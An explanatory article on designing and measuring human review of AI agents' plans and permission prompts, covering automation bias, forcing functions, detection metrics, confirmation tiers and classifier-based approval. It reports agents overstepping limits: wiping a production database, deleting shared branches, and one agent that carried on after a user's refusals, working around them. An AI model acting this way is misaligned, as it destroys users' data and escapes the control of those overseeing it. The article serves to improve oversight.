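# Requiring justification before action: how to design and test the human review of plans proposed by AI

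## What a review step is and which error it is meant to catch

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools to edit files, run commands or send messages. Many agents first propose a plan, which is a list of steps, and then wait for the user. A review step is any point at which the system waits for a person to approve, change or reject what it proposes. It may cover a whole plan or a single action, such as deleting a file. A review step for a single action is called a permission prompt. Often the person can approve with a click. Some designers want the person to do some reasoning first, such as writing down a reason or naming an assumption in the plan. It is an open question whether such designs help people tell good plans from bad ones or only make people slower and more suspicious.

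### A plan with one bad step

Suppose that a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent proposes six steps:

1. Create an empty database on the new server with the same structure as the old one.
2. Make the old database read-only, so that no records change during the move.
3. Copy all tables to the new server.
4. Compare the number of rows in each table on the two servers.
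5. Connect the company's application to the new database and allow changes again.
6. Delete the old database, since last night's backup is complete.

Step 6 is wrong because the overnight backup ran out of disk space and saved only part of the data. If the copy on the new server turns out to be damaged, the company will have no complete backup to restore. Agents have destroyed data before. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which one wiped a production database, the live database that a business runs on.

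An incorrect step, like step 6, is based on something false or would do the wrong thing. The wording of step 6 doesn't reveal the error, because the remark about the backup has the same tone as the text around it. The evidence against it is in the backup log, outside the plan.

The plan could go wrong in other ways. If step 4 is missing, the remaining five still read like a complete procedure, and a reviewer will notice the gap only by comparing the plan with their own idea of what a database move needs. If steps 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, customers go on changing records while the copy runs, and the new database lacks those changes. A reviewer who checks the steps one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them. The agent might also add an irrelevant step, such as removing accounts that nobody has used for two years. That step looks sensible, and the reviewer has to ask what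 it has to do with moving a database.

Fluent text makes these errors harder to find. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out that the reader of a plan has to judge whether the system has taken a suitable approach, which is harder than checking a single answer, and that people may accept a plan uncritically when it seems coherent and plausible. In the research that Mitchell and colleagues review, users took fluent writing as a sign of accuracy, and experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would go on to do. Reviewing the plan cannot remove the risk of relying on it in this way, because an agent may depart from a good plan once it starts work.

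### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Psychologists studied this kind of acceptance in simulated cockpits long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two forms. People make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow a machine's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. Approving step 6 with the backup log open in the next window would be an error of commission. Approving a plan that lacks the row count is closer to an error of omission, because nothing on the screen showed that the count was missing.

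Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch and events to answer. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always correct. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Undergraduates working for course credit have less at stake than a database administrator, which may inflate these figures. But the students always had the correct information in front of them, whereas the reviewer of step 6 has to find the log.

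Distrusting the aid in general would be a poor remedy for the errors it induced, because students did better with it overall. Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses and students without it averaged 83.68.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives examples of both. In the UK Post Office scandal, which involved no AI, people trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution. In a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, a bias against the automation caused the harm. Rejecting a sound plan to move the database has less dramatic consequences. Staff move it by hand and make their own mistakes, or the old server keeps running.

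Automation bias is only one cause of overreliance. A reviewer may study step 6 carefully and still approve it because they don't know that a backup job can report success after saving only half the data. Requiring more thought helps reviewers who would otherwise not check the plan, but it does much less for those who lack the knowledge to spot the error. Much of the dispute over forcing people to think is about which of these problems is more common.

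### Cognitive forcing functions

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes the user do a piece of reasoning before going on. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (Croskerry, 2003) argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could learn to interrupt them by paying attention to how they were reasoning. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) later classified forcing functions by strength. Removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards makes one kind of mistake there impossible. An if-then rule is weaker, and gentle encouragement is weaker still. Cognitive forcing functions depend on the clinician consciously applying the rule and considering the alternatives.

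Checklists are standard in aviation, and hospitals have adopted them for intensive care, surgery and diagnosis. Surgical teams also take planned time-outs. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes a diagnostic time-out as a pause in which doctors consider whether a bias or a mental shortcut has misled them. During the pause, they can imagine a future in which the diagnosis has proved wrong. A computer interface can enforce such a pause by keeping the approve button disabled until the person has answered. Researchers have applied the idea to AI recommendations, where it reduced overreliance in the first experiment, and more recently to AI plans.

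The medical evidence is mixed. Croskerry and colleagues cite good results for checklists, including fewer bloodstream infections from catheters and fewer deaths and complications after surgery. But the infection checklist had staff carry out five procedures that already had evidence behind them, which is different from reconsidering a judgment. Croskerry and colleagues also call debiasing "an inexact science" and give no published example for four of the nine forcing functions they list.

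The usual explanation of why forcing should work is the dual-process account of reasoning, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (Type 1, or System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2, or System 2). On this account, the reviewer in the database example approves step 6 on a Type 1 judgment, because the plan resembles others that went well. An interruption would make the reviewer switch to Type 2 thinking, which would then find the error. Mitchell and colleagues rely on this account when they argue that people overseeing agents do not easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task, and that the system has to support the switch.

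Research on diagnosis gives reason to doubt each link. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, found that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while reorganising their knowledge brings small but consistent gains. They accept that there are two kinds of thinking, but argue that errors may arise from both and that the extent to which biases cause diagnostic errors is not well established. Monteiro and Norman (2013), in *Diagnostic Reasoning*, had already concluded that slowing down and paying conscious attention had no effect on error rates.

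*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial of something close to a forced review step. Doctors and medical students solved ten online cases, each written to trigger a bias. After each case, one group had to complete an on-screen checklist before going on. It asked whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. This group solved an average of 2.8 cases correctly and the control group 3.1, a difference well within chance. The checklist did not reliably slow participants down either (1,472 seconds in total against 1,359), and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether they clicked through it. In that case, the second link failed and the trial did not test the third. Only 76 of 300 recruits gave usable answers, when the design called for about 168, so the trial could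 have missed a modest benefit. In separate interviews, people who used the tool spoke well of it, which is a reason not to judge a review step by whether its users like it.

Some results are more favourable. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' decisions in case scenarios, and another in which training in forcing strategies made no difference. Croskerry and colleagues cite research in which deliberate reflection on a first diagnosis led to better diagnoses in difficult cases. If knowledge matters as much as Norman and his colleagues think, the content of an interruption should matter more than its length. A reviewer who has restored backups before may need only the question "how do we know that it is complete?" A reviewer who has never restored one will gain little from another minute with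 step 6, and more from seeing the size of the backup file beside the size of the database.

### What a review step can ask for

A review step can include six kinds of demand. The right-hand column of the table is conjecture based on how each demand works, and only experiments can show whether it is correct.

| Demand | What the reviewer of the database plan does | Error it seems best suited to expose |
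|---|---|---|
| Look | Reads the six steps and clicks | An incorrect step that contradicts something the reviewer already knows |
| Judge first | Notes down how to do the move before seeing the agent's plan | A missing step |
| Give a reason | Writes why it is safe to delete the old database | An incorrect step with little to support it |
| Name an assumption | Completes the sentence "this works only if..." | An incorrect step such as step 6 |
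| Imagine a change | Works out what would happen if the copy in step 3 stopped halfway | A wrong order, or a missing safeguard |
| Search for failure | Supposes that the move has gone badly and looks for the cause | A missing step, or an irrelevant one that does damage |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several of these measures for agents. Users would record their own view before seeing the recommendation, and at high-stakes moments they would answer questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Ghosh and colleagues chose their two prompts from psychologist Diane Halpern's framework of critical thinking skills. The prompt to name an assumption exercises argument analysis, and the prompt to imagine a change exercises hypothesis testing.

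By default, the reviewer only has to look at the plan, and a reminder to look harder seems to add little. In a second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the automated aid. The prompt had no effect on either kind of error. Telling students during training that they must verify every instruction did not help either. The other five demands require the reviewer to produce something, which makes them harder to meet with a glance, though O'Sullivan and Schofield's checklist suggests that people can meet even these without much thought. They also use up the reviewer's attention, which declines as the reviewer answers more review steps (approval fatigue).

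### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (in the European Commission's consolidated text) names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article covers only high-risk systems and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article does not require a written reason or any other forcing function.

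In Skitka's research, teaching students about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. Students who learned about the bias in training made on average 2.59 errors of commission out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. For remote biometric identification, the Act goes beyond awareness and requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than students working alone, but they shared a display and one of the two had arithmetic to do, so separate verification may well be more effective.

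These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness and critical infrastructure among these uses. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that moves an ordinary company's customer database would probably fall into neither group, so its designer would be free to decide what the reviewer must do before step 6 goes ahead.

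## Deciding how to measure a better decision

A reviewer who rejects every plan has no overreliance, because they never accept a bad one. They would stop step 6 of the database plan, but the company would never move its database. A fall in overreliance is therefore weak evidence of better decisions unless we also know what happened to the good plans.

Real people show a milder form of this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of human judgments on matters such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. When AI advice contradicted a person's own view, people rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong and 66% of cases where it was right. This advice was right more often than wrong, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time they disagreed with it. Someone who saw only the 80% figure would think they were careful reviewers.

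Researchers have not settled on one way to score decisions that people make with AI. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, 8 reported underreliance, and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI. A prompt can improve one of these scores and worsen another.

### Unsafe and legitimate approval rates

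The simplest safeguard is to report two rates together. The unsafe approval rate is the share of bad proposals that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of good proposals they approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) pairs them because an interface can lower the unsafe approval rate by making reviewers reject everything.

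In one study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were bad. One bad request was to send an auditor a file of raw invoice rows, although the user had allowed only summary totals. Volunteers who saw a conventional permission prompt approved 55.0% of the bad requests and 91.7% of the good ones. Other volunteers saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of what the action would cause, given the earlier steps. They approved 24.2% of the bad requests and 85.8% of the good ones.

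Unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points and legitimate approvals by six. The two rates alone do not show how much of this apparent improvement came from better judgment and how much from reviewers becoming more suspicious.

### Discrimination and readiness to reject

Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that each plan arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad plans arouse more on average, but the amount varies from plan to plan, so some good plans look worse than some bad ones. The reviewer rejects any plan that arouses more suspicion than a certain threshold. In the simplest version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with automated aids, suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of plan and the two curves have the same width. Discrimination is the distance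 between their centres in standard deviations. Its symbol is d' ("d-prime"), and its formula is:

d' = z(share of bad plans rejected) − z(share of good plans rejected)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1.64 for 5%. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer rejects good and bad plans at the same rate, as someone tossing a coin would.

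The position of the threshold shows how ready the reviewer is to reject. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate it as:

c = −½ × [z(share of bad plans rejected) + z(share of good plans rejected)]

A reviewer with a lower c rejects more readily. In Hossain and colleagues' data, d' works out at about 1.26 for the conventional prompt and 1.77 for the fuller display, while c falls from 0.75 to 0.19. Volunteers with the fuller display were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and also more suspicious. Most of the gain in d' came from the information itself, since a plain chronological log with the same information reached about 1.60. The difference in unsafe approvals between the log and the fuller display could be due to chance.

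The threshold can also change when accuracy does not. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed reliably between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they accepted that a theme was present, so they made a different mix of mistakes. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. Such a shift matters in plan review because approving a bad plan and refusing a good one rarely do equal harm.

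The formula for d' fails for a reviewer who rejects everything, since z of 100% is infinite. Researchers avoid this by adjusting extreme rates slightly. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces 100% with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Both adjustments mislead when bad plans are rare. A reviewer who rejects all of 20 bad plans and 980 good ones gets a d' of about −1.3 under either adjustment, even though they treated every plan alike.

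### An invented example with 1,000 plans

Suppose that an agent proposes 1,000 plans, of which 20 are bad. A designer adds a prompt that makes reviewers write something before they approve, with these results:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans rejected, out of 20 | 6 (30%) | 10 (50%) |
| Good plans rejected, out of 980 | 49 (5%) | 147 (15%) |
| Unsafe approval rate | 70% | 50% |
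| Legitimate approval rate | 95% | 85% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 937 | 843 |

The prompt cut unsafe approvals from 70% to 50%, but d' fell from 1.12 (z(30%) − z(5%) = −0.52 + 1.64) to 1.04 (z(50%) − z(15%) = 0 + 1.04). With only 20 bad plans, chance could easily produce so small a drop, so the safe reading is that the prompt made reviewers more willing to reject plans but did not improve discrimination. If they had kept their d' of 1.12 and simply become strict enough to reject 15% of good plans, they would have caught about 53% of the bad ones, slightly more than the 50% they caught with the prompt.

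A prompt that only makes people stricter may still be worth having. With this one, reviewers catch four more bad plans and refuse 98 more good ones, so it is worth having only if a bad plan does more than 98/4, or 24.5, times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal wastes one hour of staff time, the average bad plan would have to waste more than 24.5 hours. The prompt would clearly be worth using if the bad plans were like deleting the only complete copy of a customer database, but not if they were like leaving a temporary file on the old server.

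That calculation leaves out review time. Reviewers answer the prompt 1,000 times to catch four more bad plans, or 250 times per plan. At 30 seconds an answer, each additional bad plan caught requires about two hours of review and comes with 24.5 wrong refusals.

The threshold of 24.5 also depends on how common bad plans are. If 100 of the 1,000 plans were bad and reviewers rejected the same shares as before, it would drop to 4.5. If half were bad, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, it would be 0.5, and the prompt would raise the share of correct decisions from 62.5% to 67.5%. With 20 bad plans in 1,000, the same behaviour lowers that share from 93.7% to 84.3%. An experiment with many bad plans can therefore make a prompt look useful when it would do harm in an office where bad plans are rare. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*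 (2018) gives the general rule that the best threshold depends on how often the problem occurs, how well the reviewer discriminates, and the harms and benefits of each outcome.

The distinction between discrimination and readiness to reject also affects which remedy a designer should try. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the performance that people lose when they use AI advice into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If people misjudge how reliable the AI is, telling them its accuracy may help. If they know its accuracy but follow it in the wrong cases, Guo and colleagues suggest cognitive forcing functions, better incentives or a better display. Designers should therefore judge a forcing function by whether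 it improves discrimination. If it only changes how readily people reject plans, a sentence stating how often the agent's plans fail might have the same effect with less effort.

### Three interventions tested on 400 people

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that allows this kind of analysis. The researchers recruited 400 people online and asked each of them to answer two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the contents of two jars from photographs. Participants first answered alone, then read advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had selected the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

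A control group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model was uncertain about. The last group received an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion, so it comes closest to a cognitive forcing function.

The table shows the results for the LSAT questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Bo and colleagues' appropriate reliance ratio divides the share of correct advice that people accepted by the share of wrong advice they accepted. The d' values follow from the same two shares.

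| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer both reduced overreliance significantly. They also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, though that increase could be due to chance, and neither improved the ratio significantly. Only the disclaimer improved it significantly (p = 0.04). That result is weak evidence for disclaimers because it was one of 12 comparisons of the ratio across the two tasks, and Skitka's "Verify" reminder had no effect. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the control group and any other group.

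On the jars, no intervention improved the ratio. The results for the implicit answer show why a fall in overreliance can mislead. If any movement towards the advice counts as accepting it, the share of people who accepted bad advice fell from 85% in the control group to 57% with the implicit answer, but acceptance of good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. d' was 0.30 in the control group and 0.26 with the implicit answer. People became more reluctant to use the advice but no better at judging it, and they spent nearly twice as long on it relative to their first attempt.

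The experiment may understate the effect of forcing functions, because even the control group had to answer before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this is itself a forcing function.

Their ratio can also rise when discrimination falls, because a ratio of acceptance rates tends to grow as people accept less of everything. In the invented example, reviewers without the prompt approve 95% of good plans and 70% of bad ones, a ratio of 1.36. With the prompt, they approve 85% and 50%, a ratio of 1.70, although their discrimination is lower. A designer who uses the ratio should also report both rates.

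### Comparing the team with people or AI alone

Besides comparing one review step with another, a study can test whether a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so the meta-analysis is not evidence that AI makes people's decisions worse.

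The average combines gains and losses. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the team did better than either (g = 0.46), but where the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. People correctly identified 81% of bird images alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

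The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone.

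For an agent that proposes plans, "AI alone" means carrying out every plan without asking. In the invented example, that would be correct 98% of the time, against 93.7% with ordinary review. But ordinary review stops six bad plans while wrongly refusing 49 good ones, so it is worth having if a bad plan does more than about eight times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Average scores that treat all mistakes alike cannot settle whether to keep a reviewer when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other. Neither meta-analysis compares a review step that forces people to reason with one that does not.

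### What live records and users' ratings leave out

In daily use a refused plan never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have worked, whereas in an experiment the researcher knows which plans are bad. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with the same problem at a Wisconsin court, where judges decided whether to require cash bail. If a judge required bail, no one could observe what the person would have done if released without it. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judge agreed with the recommendation about six percentage points more often after seeing it but made errors at the same rate, so a rise in agreement does not show that decisions have improved.

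Random assignment would work for a review prompt too. If chance decides which plans come with the prompt, the groups with and without it should contain about the same proportion of good plans. When fewer good plans run in one group, its reviewers must have refused more of them. This comparison measures the difference between the two designs, but not how many good plans reviewers refuse in total. To measure the total, a company has to insert plans that it knows to be good or bad.

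Users' ratings are much easier to collect, but they are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Someone who approves step 6 has no sign at that moment that the backup is incomplete, and a fluent plan can make them feel sure. When Bo and colleagues tested people on LSAT questions, confidence rose more after people had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had made the right choice. Trust is a general attitude to a system, so it doesn't show whether a person can discriminate between plans, and a person can trust an agent that is usually right and still miss all of its errors.

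How much people like a system often depends on how easy or pleasant it is to use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. In the study by Bo and colleagues, participants rated the advice as less helpful under all three interventions than in the control group. A designer who relied on those ratings would have dropped the disclaimer, the only intervention that showed any sign of a benefit.

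Feeling in control is also a poor guide to whether people decide well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task. People who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of those seven, while people who set general rules in advance blocked about 40% but felt just as much in control.

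Confidence is a useful measure when researchers record it for each decision and check it against the right answer. Hossain and colleagues did this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right. A lower score is better. The score was 0.210 with the conventional prompt and 0.143 with the fuller display, so the volunteers with more information had a more accurate sense of when they might be wrong.

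## Choosing where to stop the agent and ask

An agent that moves a database may run a hundred commands to complete the six steps of its plan. The designer can have the reviewer approve the plan once, approve every command, or approve only the commands that meet some test. This choice determines what the reviewer sees at each stop and how much attention they have left by step six.

### The whole plan or each action

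The plan is the only place where the reviewer sees all the steps together. If the agent hasn't planned to count the rows after copying the tables, the reviewer can notice the omission only in the plan, because the permission prompt for the copy looks the same whether or not a check follows.

Rejecting a plan also rules out a whole approach, whereas rejecting one command may only lead the agent to try another route. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which later stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee felt the agent had worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or every way of reaching the same end.

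A permission prompt has its own advantages. It shows the exact command, including the server it will delete from, and it can come after the agent has produced useful evidence, such as the row counts from step 4, which don't exist when the user approves the plan.

However, users can see a command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, part of the cause was a prompt that gave the user too little information to judge by. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

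### Grounds for stopping

The agent has the most reason to stop and ask when the user cannot undo the action. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered from the harm, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss. If an action is easy to reverse, the user can check the result afterwards instead.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Step 6 of the database plan would be reversible if last night's backup were complete. The agent wrongly believes it is, so if the agent sorted its own actions by reversibility, it would put step 6 in the wrong group. A safer rule is to treat every deletion as permanent until someone has tested the backup by restoring the data from it.

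Designers can also make some actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them all at once. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. This approach cannot undo sending an email or reading a password, so the agent still needs to stop and ask before those actions.

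Another reason to stop the agent is that its next action would reach beyond the files the user has given it. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, the harm extended to system files, personal files or secrets outside the project. In the other 58% it stayed inside the project, so a rule that stops the agent only when it leaves the project would miss most of these cases.

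The agent may also be unsure what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Here a specific question ("which job?") is likely to work better than a request for approval, because the user has to supply the missing information.

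Practitioners already say they take more care in these situations. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Singapore's governance framework for agents similarly calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

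### Tiers of confirmation, supervision and refusal

Companies use these grounds to sort actions into tiers. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) set out an influential version for Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm.

| Tier | What the agent does | Examples |
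|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Asks before it completes the action | Making a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event |
| Supervised use ("watch mode") | Pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page | Working on an email site |
| Refusal | Declines the task | Banking transactions, buying or selling shares |

OpenAI first ran the agent on 100 typical tasks without safeguards. It made 13 errors, eight of which the user could reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. In a test of 607 tasks with the safeguards on, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. It also refused 94% of the tasks in the top tier.

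OpenAI estimated that the safeguards, mainly confirmations, reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. But a confirmation helps only if the user notices the mistake. If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, confirmations alone can prevent 90% of mistakes only if users catch about 98% of the mistakes they are shown.

The tiers have changed little since. In its current guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tells developers to have the user confirm purchases, anything that sends data out, and changes that destroy something or are hard to undo. Entering sensitive details in a form counts as sending data. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises sorting actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval. Bengio and colleagues describe a system from the software company LangChain that lets the reviewer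 edit an action as well as approve or reject it. Editing is useful when one detail of an otherwise sound proposal is wrong.

### Anthropic's data on permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how people answer these requests. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that allows or blocks each action) handles most approvals instead of the user.

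Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything written in a general programming language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

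A high approval rate may only mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

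The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases where they disagreed make it possible to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have caught six more commands but still let 110 through. The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

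Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and done different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

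### How far the figures can be trusted

Anthropic chose which of these numbers to publish while making the case for its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. A database administrator who sees a command to delete the company's customer records has much more reason to stop and read. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for people guarding their own work, although nobody has measured by how much.

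The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been people who approve quickly anyway.

Users rejected 3% of prompts and 39% of plans, possibly because they pay attention to plans and click through prompts. The gap could also have other causes. Plans may contain more faults than single commands do. A user may also reject a plan that has no error in it because they prefer another method, want a smaller change, or realise on reading it that they worded the request badly. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way of revising it. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans users approved, so the 39% does not show how well users tell good plans from bad ones. Measuring that would take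 an experiment with errors planted in plans, like the one with commands.

The August article also doesn't report how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. This rate matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% in the experiment. The earlier Anthropic article gives the rate for an older version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

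The missing rate is unlikely to reverse the result. If the testers refused harmless commands as rarely as real users refuse prompts, 3% of the time, their d' would be about 0.8. The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands, so its d' would fall that low only if it also blocked about two thirds of the harmless ones. One of Anthropic's customers reports that only about 10% of its sessions contain any block.

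In most of its misses, the older classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user knows best what they agreed to, which is a reason to keep some points where the agent stops and asks. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

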